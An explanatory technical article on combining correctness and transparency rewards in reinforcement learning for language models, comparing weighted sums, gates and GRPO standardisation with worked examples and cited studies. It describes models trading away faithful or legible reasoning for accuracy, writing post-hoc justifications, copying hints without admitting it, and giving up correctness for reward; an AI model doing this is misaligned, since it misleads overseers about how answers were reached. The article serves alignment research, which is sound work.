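# Combining task rewards with transparency rewards in reinforcement learning: sums, gates, constraints and priorities

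## Task rewards, transparency rewards and the single score that training needs

In reinforcement learning, a system makes attempts, receives a numerical score for each one, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Developers of large language models use it late in training, after a model has learned to write from large amounts of text. In mathematics, programming and puzzles, the score usually comes from checking the final answer. This score is the task reward, and it is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Many of these models also write a chain of thought, the reasoning text that precedes the answer. People hope to use that text to find mistakes and to notice when a model reached its answer in a way nobody intended.

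Checking only the final answer gives the model no reason to keep its written reasoning useful. Researchers have therefore tried a second score, the transparency reward, for reasoning that others can follow, that reflects how the model got its answer, or that admits what went wrong. The two scores can conflict, so the designer needs a rule for handling both. The designer can add them, give one only when the model has earned the other, require a minimum level of one, rank them in strict order, or keep them apart in training. Depending on the rule, a model may be able to gain reward by trading honesty for performance or performance for honesty.

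### How a score changes a model

A language model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from probabilities that its parameters determine. Training adjusts the parameters to raise the average reward over the model's own responses. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traces this objective through the main algorithms in the field. There are too many possible responses to list, so the algorithm samples some, scores them, and moves the parameters in the direction that makes each sampled response more probable, by an amount proportional to its score. In the simplest case, which *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) calls outcome-level reward, the model receives a single number for the whole response, after the last token.

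The raw score is a poor guide on its own. A reward of 1 means little on a question that the model always gets right and a great deal on one that it nearly always gets wrong. Algorithms therefore use an advantage, which measures how much better a response did than the model's usual response to the same prompt. Earlier methods trained a second network, about as large as the model itself, to estimate what was usual. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, dispenses with that network. It samples a group of responses to one prompt (64 in the original experiments) and compares them with each other:

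Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here rᵢ is the reward of response i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Subtracting μ and dividing by σ is called group standardisation. Every token in the response receives the same advantage Aᵢ. Training makes the response more probable if Aᵢ is positive and less probable if it is negative. Two further terms in the objective keep the model from changing too much in one step or drifting too far from its starting point.

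Suppose a model writes four responses to a question and only the first is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The correct response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If two of the four were correct, the advantages would be +1 and −1, so training reinforces a correct response more strongly when correct responses are rarer. Shen and colleagues point out that if all four responses got the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question.

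### Why two rewards end in one update

The same four responses can also receive a transparency reward. The first response is correct but unreadable and earns 0 for transparency. The second is wrong but clear and earns 1, and the other two earn 0. The first response gets +1.73 and the second −0.58 under the task reward, and these figures swap under the transparency reward. A training step can only make a given response more or less probable, so the two judgements have to be combined into one number. Shen and colleagues describe this difficulty as structural, because a single scalar can represent correctness, safety and user preference together only as a weighted sum, and the weights need tuning by hand.

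The order of combining and standardising the rewards also matters. The straightforward way to use GRPO is to add the weighted rewards, then standardise the total. *Decomposer*, a study of turning symbolic music into programs, gives the main objection to this order.

According to *Decomposer* (2026), a reward that varies widely within a group of responses can dominate the total, whatever weights the designer chose. For example, if half the responses are correct and all the clarity scores lie between 0.8 and 0.9, the differences in total reward come almost entirely from correctness.

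Standardising the total also erases information. Suppose the two responses in one group have total rewards of 0 and 1, because the better one earns one of the two rewards, while those in a second group have totals of 0 and 2, because the better one earns both. Standardising turns both pairs of totals into −1 and +1, so a response gets no more credit for earning both rewards than for earning one. *GDPO* (2026) proposes standardising each reward separately within the group and then adding the results. The first group still gets −1 and +1, but the second gets −2 and +2, before a final rescaling across the whole batch. This method still combines the rewards into a single score. Even if a designer trains for the two goals in separate stages, both stages affect the parameters of the same model.

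### Legibility, faithfulness and candid self-report

Transparency covers several properties, and a model can have one without the others.

Legibility is how easily a person or a weaker model can follow and check the written reasoning. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, turned it into a score by training a smaller model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution is correct, and rewarding the larger model when the verifier accepted its solution. Acceptance is informative only if the verifier also rejects wrong solutions written to fool it, and their definition of legibility includes both requirements. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, use a related measure, sufficiency. They delete the answer from the reasoning and have a verifier work it out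 twice, once with the original question and once from the reasoning alone. The reasoning scores 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise. They call the test permissive because reasoning can pass it with steps missing.

Faithfulness is how far the written reasoning reflects what actually produced the answer. Researchers cannot determine this just by reading the text, so they alter the text and see how the answer changes. Yu and colleagues cut the reasoning off after each token, force the model to answer immediately, and compare the probability of its eventual answer at that point with the probability after the full text. They measure the gap with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions. The average gap is the causal importance of the reasoning. A value of zero means that the model had in effect settled on its answer before it wrote any reasoning.

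Other scores measure faithfulness less directly. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a model's partial reasoning to other models and rewards the original model each time one of them continues to the same answer. This relies on the hypothesis that reasoning others can follow is also more faithful, and the score arguably measures legibility at least as much as faithfulness. *Faithful GRPO* (Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge model to check whether the reasoning entails the answer. This catches a model that argues for "lamp" and then answers "box", but it can miss a justification invented after the fact, because that justification can still entail the answer.

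In candid self-report, a model explicitly admits what influenced its answer or what went wrong. To test for this, researchers usually ask a question with and without a hint that suggests an answer, then count how often the model's text credits the hint in cases where the model changed its answer. Sivakumaran and colleagues use this count as a measure and, in one comparison, also as a reward.

A model's reasoning can easily have one of these properties without the others. A textbook derivation written for an answer the model had already chosen is legible but unfaithful. If the model instead depends heavily on notes too compressed for any reader to check, its reasoning is faithful but illegible. Reasoning that discloses in one plain sentence that the model followed a hint may still be unclear elsewhere.

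### Why the task reward is not enough

Training on correctness alone has repeatedly lowered these measures. In experiments by Kirchner and colleagues, it left people slower and less accurate at judging a model's solutions. Sivakumaran and colleagues found that it cut hint admission by 1.8 percentage points and rated legibility by 2.1 points. When Kancheti and colleagues trained a model on questions about images, accuracy rose from 57.7% to 65.1%, but the share of responses whose reasoning did not support the answer also rose, from 7.4% to 26.1%. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) cites several further studies in which outcome rewards raised accuracy without making the reasoning faithful or causally important. The measures do not always fall, though. When Yu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 40 kinds of puzzle, causal importance fell on 19 and sufficiency on 17, but both rose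 reliably where accuracy had improved by more than 50 points. They suspect the model can solve many of the other puzzles without written reasoning, and a version they trained to answer directly did about as well on the puzzles where both measures ended low. When a model does not need written reasoning to solve a problem, a reward for the answer does nothing to keep that reasoning informative.

### Four outcomes and two trades

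If one treats transparency as a yes-or-no matter, like correctness, every response falls into one of four boxes.

| | Transparent | Opaque |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | Joint success: earns both rewards | Earns the task reward only |
| **Wrong** | Earns the transparency reward only | Earns neither |

The designer wants responses that earn both rewards. If that is difficult for the model, training may instead teach it to earn only one, whichever scores higher.

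A model gives up transparency for correctness when it becomes more accurate by writing reasoning that is harder to follow or less faithful to how it works. On puzzles that ask for a series of operations on a matrix, Yu and colleagues saw accuracy improve while the reasoning shrank to vague plans with no intermediate results. Such a shift is hard to detect from the task reward. In an arithmetic experiment in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), the training problems came with hints, 75% of them correct, so a model could score about 75% by copying the hints without doing the arithmetic. Ordinary reinforcement learning levelled off near that score, and accuracy alone could not show whether the written arithmetic had played any part.

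A model might also make the opposite trade and give up correctness for transparency. It might drop a difficult method that it cannot explain well and offer an easily followed argument for a wrong answer. Kancheti and colleagues counted their consistency score only on correct answers so that a model could not satisfy the judge with coherent arguments for wrong answers.

Either trade can be acceptable. An opaque answer may do no harm if there is another way to check it, and a clear wrong answer at least lets a reader find the error. The danger is that the scoring rule will reward one of these trades when nobody has decided that it is worthwhile.

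### Three policies as a running example

Three invented policies make the rules easier to compare. A policy is a model considered as a way of producing responses. The opaque solver is usually right but almost never transparent. The clear solver is right slightly less often but nearly always transparent. The clear guesser is always transparent but mostly wrong. We assume that correctness and transparency are independent within each policy, so the probability that a response is both correct and transparent is the product of the two rates.

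| Policy | Correct | Transparent | Joint success | Correct but opaque | Wrong but transparent | Wrong and opaque |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque solver | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Clear solver | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Clear guesser | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |

In real models, correctness and transparency may not be independent. A model that writes clearly only when its answer is correct would have a higher joint success rate than the product of the two separate rates. But the three policies would rank in the same order even without independence. Given their rates of correct and transparent responses, the joint success rate is at most 0.1 for the opaque solver, exactly 0.2 for the clear guesser, and at least 0.6 for the clear solver.

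## The case for adding the rewards together

The simplest way to choose among the three policies is to add up what each one earns. The designer picks a weight w, and every response receives

R = task reward + w × transparency reward

If both rewards are either 0 or 1 and the transparency reward has weight w, a response that is both correct and transparent earns 1 + w, one that is only correct earns 1, one that is only transparent earns w, and one that is neither earns 0. The weight is therefore an exchange rate, with one more transparent response worth w correct answers. Anyone can see that rate in the formula and dispute it, whereas a threshold or a sequence of training stages implies a rate without stating it.

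The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so a policy's score depends only on its two rates.

| Policy | Average reward | w = 0.1 | w = 1 | w = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque solver | 0.8 + 0.1w | **0.81** | 0.90 | 1.40 |
| Clear solver | 0.7 + 0.9w | 0.79 | **1.60** | 6.10 |
| Clear guesser | 0.2 + 1.0w | 0.30 | 1.20 | **6.20** |

The clear solver scores 0.1 lower than the opaque solver on correctness but 0.8 higher on transparency, so its total reward is higher when w exceeds 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. The clear guesser scores a further 0.5 lower on correctness and only 0.1 higher on transparency, so it overtakes the clear solver only when w exceeds 5. The clear solver therefore has the highest total reward when w is between 0.125 and 5. Because the upper limit is 40 times the lower one, a designer with only a rough idea of the right weight would probably still get the policy that most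 people would want. The range depends on the policies available, however. If the clear solver were correct only 40% of the time, it would have the highest total reward only for weights between 0.5 and 2.

A sum also gives the model something to learn from nearly every question. Suppose all four responses to a hard problem are wrong. They all get the same task reward, so the model can't learn anything from that reward alone. If only one of the four is clear, it still gets the highest total reward, and the model can learn to write clearly on problems that it cannot yet solve.

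A simple sum doesn't measure how often an answer is both correct and transparent. Two policies can each be correct half the time and transparent half the time, with one transparent exactly when it is correct and the other exactly when it is wrong. Both average 0.5 + 0.5w, although the second never produces a correct answer that a reader can check.

### Which trade-offs a sum can reach

The classic theoretical objection to weighted sums is that some reasonable compromises are not the best choice at any weight. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy improves on it in one reward without doing worse in the other, and the set of such policies is the Pareto front. Suppose there is no clear solver, and the only policies are the opaque solver, the clear guesser and a middling policy with 0.4 correctness and 0.5 transparency. The middling policy is Pareto optimal, since each of the others beats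 it on one reward and loses on the other. But it outscores the opaque solver only if w is above 1 and the clear guesser only if w is below 0.4, so no weight makes it the best choice.

This happens in practice with algorithms that learn a fixed best action for each situation. In *Deep Sea Treasure*, a standard test problem, a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) reports that, on a version with a concave front, a weighted sum missed solutions in the non-convex stretches even with 11 weight settings, and lost some it had found earlier in training. Pareto Q-learning, which keeps track of the whole front instead of a single total, missed only one solution.

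The objection mostly fails once a policy can randomise. A policy that uses the opaque solver a third of the time and the clear guesser the rest gets 0.4 correctness and 0.7 transparency, which beats the middling policy outright. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) proved in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that with randomised policies the set of achievable average rewards is convex, meaning it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* that the set is also a polytope, a shape with flat sides and a finite number of corners. This means every Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of the rewards for some set of positive weights.

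Language models draw each token at random, so the result for randomised policies is the relevant one. That result assumes that every randomised policy is available. A real network can represent only some of them, and training searches near its starting point, so training may not find a good compromise, for reasons unrelated to adding the rewards.

More elaborate formulas do not extend the range of results either, as long as they use only the two averages. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) considers any objective that improves whenever one average cost falls and the others stay the same. The optimum lies on the Pareto front and can be reached by mixing no more deterministic policies than there are objectives, so two rewards require at most two policies. This result does not cover a correctness gate, because the two averages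 do not show how often a response is both correct and transparent.

Intermediate levels of transparency are still hard to obtain by adjusting the weight. At w = 0.125, the opaque solver, the clear solver and every mixture of the two score 0.8125. A slightly lower weight makes the opaque solver best, with transparency of 0.1, and a slightly higher one makes the clear solver best, with 0.9. A designer who wanted transparency of 0.5 could not reliably get it this way. Qiu and colleagues show the same difficulty with two actions, one worth 0.2 and 0.8 on the two rewards and the other worth 0.8 and 0.2. Under equal weights, all mixtures of the actions tie, and under any other weights, always choosing one of the actions scores best.

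They prefer Tchebycheff scalarisation, which measures how far each reward falls short of its best achievable level, multiplies the shortfalls by weights, and minimises the largest. In their example, equal weights select an even mixture, and other weights select other mixtures. A less drastic remedy is to keep the sum and add a strongly concave term. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this stabilises training in one existing method, CAPQL, without changing the underlying weighted sum. GRPO's penalty for drifting from the starting model should have a similar effect, since it makes the best policy shift gradually as the weight changes instead of jumping from one corner to another.

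Early multi-objective work on language models used weights to offer a choice of trade-offs. It grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's judgements of answers supply the reward. Rewarded soups, a method from 2023, trained a separate copy of the model on each reward and averaged the copies' parameters in chosen proportions. MODPO, also from 2023, built the weights into direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reinforcement-learning stage. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the work that followed: methods that condition a model on the desired preferences, methods that aim for the Pareto front, weights that adapt during training and, most recently, changes to how GRPO turns several rewards into one advantage.

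### A sum that gives no reason to trade

There is one case where theory rules out both trades, provided the weight is small enough. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to follow each answer with its confidence, a number q between 0 and 1. This is a narrow kind of candid self-report, in which the model discloses how likely its answer is to be wrong. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a weighted version of their reward is

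R = c − w(q − c)²

They set w to 1. The squared error is the Brier score, which forecasters have long used to grade probabilities.

Suppose an answer has a chance p of being correct. Its average squared error is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which rearranges to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The choice of q affects only the first term, and that term is zero when q equals p. The model therefore does best to report its true chance of success, whatever the weight. Its expected reward is then

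p − w × p(1 − p)

The combined reward should also be highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be correct. The penalty p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5 and zero at p = 0, so a model might prefer an answer that is sure to be wrong to one that could be right. The slope of the expected reward is 1 − w + 2wp, which equals 1 − w at p = 0, so the reward rises with p over the whole range only if w is at most 1.

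| Chance of being correct | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward, w = 1 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.5625 | 1 |
| Expected reward, w = 2 | 0 | −0.125 | 0 | 0.375 | 1 |

With w = 2, an honest attempt with a 25% chance of success has an expected reward of 0.25 − 2 × 0.1875 = −0.125. Deliberate nonsense with a stated confidence of zero earns 0, which is also more than the expected reward of any other honest attempt with less than a 50% chance of success. The model would be perfectly candid about its confidence but would give up correctness on these questions. Damani and colleagues raise this concern about earlier methods that rewarded calibration alone, which amounts to giving calibration unlimited weight.

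The proof covers other measures of confidence only if they are bounded. The logarithmic score penalises a confident mistake without limit. It fails the condition at every positive weight, because the penalty for uncertainty outweighs the expected reward for being correct when an answer's chance of success is small enough.

Even at w = 1, the incentive to solve hard problems is weaker than under the task reward alone. The expected reward is then p², so raising the chance of success p from 0 to 0.1 adds only 0.01, compared with 0.1 without the confidence term. This weaker incentive did little harm in the experiments. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs to make many answers uncertain. Accuracy on the standard test questions was 62.1%,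 against 63.0% for training on correctness alone. Expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, fell from 0.37 to 0.03. In mathematics, accuracy was 72.7% against 72.9%, and calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

The instruction to analyse uncertainty was not enough to produce this result. When the model trained only on correctness received the same instruction, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only to 0.34. The benefit also shrank on six unfamiliar sets of questions, where the HotpotQA model had a calibration error of 0.21, much better than the 0.46 from training on correctness alone but still large. It sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be correct.

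The proof relies on two features that most transparency rewards lack. First, a model can change its stated confidence without changing its answer, so reporting confidence honestly need not reduce accuracy. Second, the grader has access to the correct answer, so it can compare stated confidence with how often the model is right over many answers. Written reasoning may help to produce the answer, and making it simpler can change the result. Scores for legibility or faithfulness usually come from a proxy, such as another model's judgement. A weight of 1 or less therefore offers no similar guarantee for legibility or faithfulness rewards.

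### What group standardisation does to the weights

Damani and colleagues trained with GRPO, subtracting each group's mean reward but not dividing by the standard deviation. They thought leaving out the division might help the model learn from badly miscalibrated answers. The division also matters for any summed reward, because it can cancel the weight the designer chose.

In the earlier example of four wrong responses, one of which is clear, a transparency weight of 0.01 gives total rewards of 0.01, 0, 0 and 0. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor of 0.01, so the clear response receives an advantage of about +1.73, the same as with a weight of 1 or 100. This also happens when all the responses are correct, so on very easy and very hard questions a small transparency reward has the same effect as a large one. The weight limits the influence of transparency only in groups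 where correctness also varies.

Standardisation also causes the opposite problem: it can erase real differences. In the earlier two-response example from *GDPO*, totals of (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2) all get the same advantages.

Leaving out the division restores part of the difference, since (0, 1) becomes −0.5 and +0.5 while (0, 2) becomes −1 and +1. But this does not work reliably. *GDPO* reports a test in which small models learned to call software tools, with one reward for the correct call and another for the required format. Without the division, a 1.5-billion-parameter model used the required format in 0% of test responses. A likely reason is that the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so format differences had little effect once standardisation no longer enlarged them.

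Standardising each reward separately, as *GDPO* recommends, applies the weights afterwards:

A = A(task) + w × A(transparency)

This keeps (0, 1) and (0, 2) distinct. In the group of four wrong responses, the clear one gets w × 1.73 before the final rescaling across the batch, so a small weight again has a small effect. On the tool-calling test, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 32.8% accuracy with this method, compared with 30.2% with ordinary GRPO, and its rate of correct formatting was 80.7%, compared with 76.3%.

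However, standardising the rewards separately changes what the weight *w* means, because it now compares standard deviations instead of raw rewards. Suppose one response in a group of 16 is correct and half are transparent. The standard deviation is about 0.24 for the task reward and 0.5 for the transparency reward. After each reward is divided by its standard deviation, a transparent response is worth about 0.48*w* correct answers in that group, and the figure will differ for the next question. This favours whichever success is rarer, which may be sensible, but the designer can no longer read the exchange rate between the two rewards from the formula. *GDPO* also tested different weights and found that moderate changes often had little effect when one reward was much easier to earn.

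The method also cannot resolve a complete conflict between the two rewards. Suppose two responses earn only the task reward and a third earns only the transparency reward. All three totals are 1, so ordinary GRPO provides no learning signal. *GDPO* presents this pattern as one where standardising each reward separately gives non-zero advantages. Each reward's advantages are indeed non-zero, but the two sets are exact opposites, so at equal weights they still add up to zero.

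He, Bi and colleagues later pointed out in *SAW* (2026) that standardising each reward separately amplifies noise once a model has almost mastered one of them. In their example, meaningless fluctuations of 0.05 become advantages of 1.41, nearly as large as the 1.73 from a real difference in the other reward. To correct this, they weight each reward by its coefficient of variation across the batch, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Adding this weighting to GDPO raised the tool-calling accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model from 35.6% to 36.6%, and that of a 1.5-billion-parameter model by only 0.2 points.

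Wang and colleagues instead reduce the weight of each reward as its average approaches the maximum. If a reward has reached a fraction s of its range, they multiply its weight by (1 − s) raised to a chosen power. On mathematics problems, this beat GDPO on correctness in 12 of 15 comparisons. The rule would be risky for transparency. At the clear solver's rates, 0.9 for transparency and 0.7 for correctness, a power of 1 multiplies the transparency weight by 0.1 and the correctness weight by 0.3, which cuts the relative weight of transparency to a third. Leaving standardisation aside, a stated weight of 0.3 would act like 0.1, and at that weight the opaque solver scores higher. The weight would recover only after the model had started to become less transparent. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their rule does not require the model to preserve what it has already mastered.

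*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) introduces Correlation-Normalized GRPO, which stays closer to the original sum. It keeps the weighted total, subtracts the group mean, and changes only the divisor. The variance of a total is the sum of the variances and covariances of its parts, so a reward with a large numerical range can dominate the variance. In one of the paper's examples, one of three rewards accounts for 91% of the total. The method replaces the covariances with correlations, which do not depend on range. With two rewards that both vary, the divisor is the square root of 2 + 2ρ, where ρ is the correlation between them.

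In the group of four wrong responses, only transparency varies, the divisor is 1, and the clear response's advantage is proportional to w, as the designer intended. But the divisor shrinks when correctness and transparency favor different responses, so the model takes larger steps on those questions. On four coding benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model solved an average of 51.5% of problems with this method, against 48.9% with GDPO and 47.3% with GRPO. These comparisons used rewards for code quality, formatting or length, and it is uncertain how far the gains would carry over to a reward for transparency, which is harder to measure.

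### Sums in use

The best-known use of a summed transparency reward is in the training of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its predecessor, R1-Zero, had learned from rewards for correct answers and for a basic format, and its reasoning was often hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For R1, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company added a language-consistency reward, the share of words in the chain of thought that belong to the target language:

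language reward = words in the target language / all words

DeepSeek used a simple measure of one part of legibility, the share of words in the target language, and added it directly to the other rewards. Raising that share from 80% to 100% adds 0.2 to the reward, while a correct answer adds 1, so the model has little reason to give up a correct answer for more consistent language. But when all responses in a group are equally correct, standardising the rewards within the group lets even small differences in language determine the whole update.

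DeepSeek tested the reward on a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model. Language consistency gradually fell during training without the reward but stayed stable with it. With the reward, performance was about the same in mathematics and slightly worse in coding. DeepSeek accepted the drop because people preferred the more readable output.

*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that R1 still mixed languages despite the reward. It also found that forcing models to reason in Latin or Chinese script improved their answers to questions in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. For speakers of those languages, a stronger reward for reasoning in the language of the question might reduce accuracy more than DeepSeek's test suggests.

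A sum can also help to train the judge that supplies rewards to another model. In *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a judge called the Thinking-supervised Reward Model. For each sentence of an answer, it first decides whether the sentence agrees with the supporting documents, then reasons about that finding, and finally decides whether the sentence is true. By "faithfulness" they mean agreement with the documents, not whether a model's reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. In their example, a document giving 1949 as the publication year of *1984* seems to support the claim that George Orwell wrote the book in 1949, but he wrote it in 1948.

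The judge learned first from human-labelled examples and then by reinforcement learning. Its reward for each sentence was

r = c + 0.5f

where c scores its verdict on truth and f its verdict on agreement with the documents. A judge that gets only the second verdict right can thus still learn something from the sentence.

The plain sum was better than rewarding correctness alone, but the gain was limited. Rewarding correctness alone made the judge worse at finding false sentences and picking out the worst of several answers than it had been after training on the labelled examples. With the 0.5f term added, the judge improved on that starting point only at picking out the worst answer. It improved on both measures only when Ma and colleagues also gave it an extra reward for spotting false sentences and a penalty for missing them. About 87% of the sentences in their data were true, so a judge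 could score well by approving almost everything, and rewarding agreement with the documents did not correct that imbalance. Even with the extra reward the gains were small, with the score for finding false sentences rising from 0.338 to 0.345.

They then used the finished judge in a second sum, which added its correctness score to another model's rating of how useful the answer was. Training on this sum gave better results on both measures than training on either reward alone. On 94 difficult search queries, the untrained model gave 48 completely correct answers. Training on usefulness alone raised this to 53, on the judge's score alone to 50, and on the sum to 59. On usefulness, the model trained on the sum won 43 comparisons against the untrained model, while the models trained on the separate rewards won 34 and 33.

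## The case for paying one reward only when the other is earned

A sum rewards each success separately, so a clear but wrong answer earns w and a correct but unreadable one earns 1, whether or not the designer wants more of either. With a gate, the designer makes one reward a condition and the other counts only in responses that meet it, so one of these two answers earns nothing.

If the condition is correctness C, with transparency T and a threshold t, the hard gate is

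R = C + λT when C ≥ t, and R = C otherwise

Here λ is the size of the transparency bonus. *GDPO* describes this kind of gate for any pair of rewards. When both rewards are either 0 or 1, the formula simplifies to C(1 + λT). Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, divide it by the largest possible score, which gives the normalised gate:

R = C(1 + λT) / (1 + λ)

The division makes λ easier to interpret without changing which response scores higher. At λ = 1, a correct but opaque answer receives half the reward of one that is also transparent, and at λ = 3 it receives a quarter.

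Both formulas are correctness gates. Swapping C and T gives a transparency gate, T(1 + λC) / (1 + λ), where λ is the bonus for correctness. Under this gate, an opaque response earns no reward even if it is correct. The product, CT, rewards a response only if it is both correct and transparent, and both normalised gates approach CT as λ grows.

A soft gate has no threshold. It multiplies the bonus by a number that rises gradually with correctness, which helps when an answer can be partly right. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, uses

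R = C + C × σ(C) × B

where B is the total of the secondary rewards and penalties and σ(C) = 1 / (1 + e^−C). The table sets B to λT.

| Outcome | Hard gate | Normalised gate | Soft gate | Product | Transparency gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and transparent | 1 + λ | 1 | 1 + 0.73λ | 1 | 1 |
| Correct but opaque | 1 | 1/(1 + λ) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong but transparent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/(1 + λ) |
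| Wrong and opaque | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If writing clearly is much easier than solving the problem, a model trained on the sum of the two rewards can earn the clarity reward on every question, even when its answer is wrong. A correctness gate gives no clarity reward for wrong answers. Under the gate, a correct and clear answer still scores higher than a correct but unclear one, so the model has a reason to write clearly wherever it can solve the problem.

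Unlike a sum, a gate also gives an average reward that depends on how often a policy is correct and transparent at the same time. The two policies in the earlier example are each correct half the time and transparent half the time. With the normalised gate at λ = 1, the one that is transparent exactly when it is correct averages a reward of 0.5, and the one that is transparent exactly when it is wrong averages 0.25.

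### Which trade each gate blocks

On the running example, a policy's average score under a correctness gate is its rate of correct answers plus λ times its joint success rate, all divided by 1 + λ. Under a transparency gate, the rate of transparent answers replaces the rate of correct answers.

| Policy | Correctness gate, λ = 0.1 | Correctness gate, λ = 1 | Transparency gate, λ = 0.1 | Transparency gate, λ = 1 | Product |
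|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque solver | **0.73** | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Clear solver | 0.69 | **0.67** | 0.88 | **0.77** | **0.63** |
| Clear guesser | 0.20 | 0.20 | **0.93** | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Under a correctness gate, the clear guesser never comes first, because it earns nothing on the 80% of questions it gets wrong. The opaque solver leads the clear solver by 0.1 in correct answers but trails it by 0.55 in joint success, so it comes first whenever λ is below 0.1/0.55, or about 0.18. Under a transparency gate, the opaque solver never comes first, but the clear guesser does if the correctness bonus is below 0.1/0.43, or about 0.23. These limits depend little on the assumption that correctness and transparency are independent. If each policy keeps the same two rates, then whatever the overlap between them, the first limit stays between 0.14 and 0.20 and the second between 0.20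 and 0.25.

A correctness gate therefore protects performance but does not by itself protect honesty. A model that gives up transparency to become more accurate loses only the bonus. In this example, favoring the clear solver takes a larger bonus with a gate than with a sum (0.18 instead of 0.125), because under the gate the clear solver gets no reward for its clear wrong answers.

The gate also protects performance only up to a point. It gives no reward for clear wrong answers, but it can still favour a model that gets fewer answers right and explains them better. Under the normalised gate, a policy's average score lies between its accuracy divided by 1 + λ and its accuracy, so the highest-scoring policy must be at least 1/(1 + λ) times as accurate as the most accurate one. At λ = 1, it could be as little as half as accurate. For example, a perfectly transparent policy that is right 45%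 of the time scores 0.45, just above the opaque solver's 0.44.

When every response in a group is correct, group standardisation cancels out the size of the bonus, as it does with a sum, so a small λ may still improve transparency on questions the model reliably solves. When every response is wrong, all the scores are zero, so standardisation has no differences to enlarge. This avoids one of the problems it causes for sums.

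### Correctness as the condition

Kancheti and colleagues used a correctness gate, counting consistency only on correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues likewise rewarded their larger model for convincing the verifier only when its solution was correct.

*GDPO* also tests a gate in the setting where moderate changes of weight had little effect, with response length as the second goal. A 7-billion-parameter model first earned a length reward for every response under 4,000 tokens. When it earned that reward only if the answer was also correct, accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, and the share of overlong responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. With the gate in place, lowering the length reward's weight steadily loosened the limit, as a designer would expect. The gate protected correctness at the expense of the second goal, as in the running example.

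Verma adopted the soft gate after a weighted sum failed. The model was a 4-billion-parameter agent that answered questions by searching a collection of documents. Its task reward was F1, which gives partial credit for word overlap with the reference answer. It also earned a reward for grounding, meaning that the words of its answer appeared in the passages it had retrieved, and lost reward for excessive searches, repeated queries and malformed commands. Between steps 500 and 1,000 of training, the share of held-out questions it answered exactly right fell from about 26.8% to 19.9%, while the training reward was about 0.50 and grounding reached about 88%. Around step 1,302, the outputs degenerated into overlong, truncated text. The collapse recurred after Verma doubled the maximum length.

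The soft gate multiplied all the secondary terms by F1 × σ(F1), which is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.05 at an F1 of 0.1, 0.31 at 0.5 and 0.73 at 1. According to Verma, the agent then no longer increased its reward by getting worse at the task. A comparison run without the gate did not collapse, but it performed worse. The size of the improvement is unclear because two evaluations of the best agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave average scores of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma has not explained the difference.

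One of Verma's reasons for preferring the soft gate, that it keeps the reward differentiable, is weak because GRPO never differentiates the reward. Partial credit is a better reason. A nearly correct answer gains something from being grounded, so the model can learn grounding before it gets many answers exactly right. But partial credit also lets the model trade some correctness for grounding. If the secondary terms can add up to 1, a fully grounded answer with an F1 of 0.5 scores 0.81, slightly more than an ungrounded answer with an F1 of 0.8.

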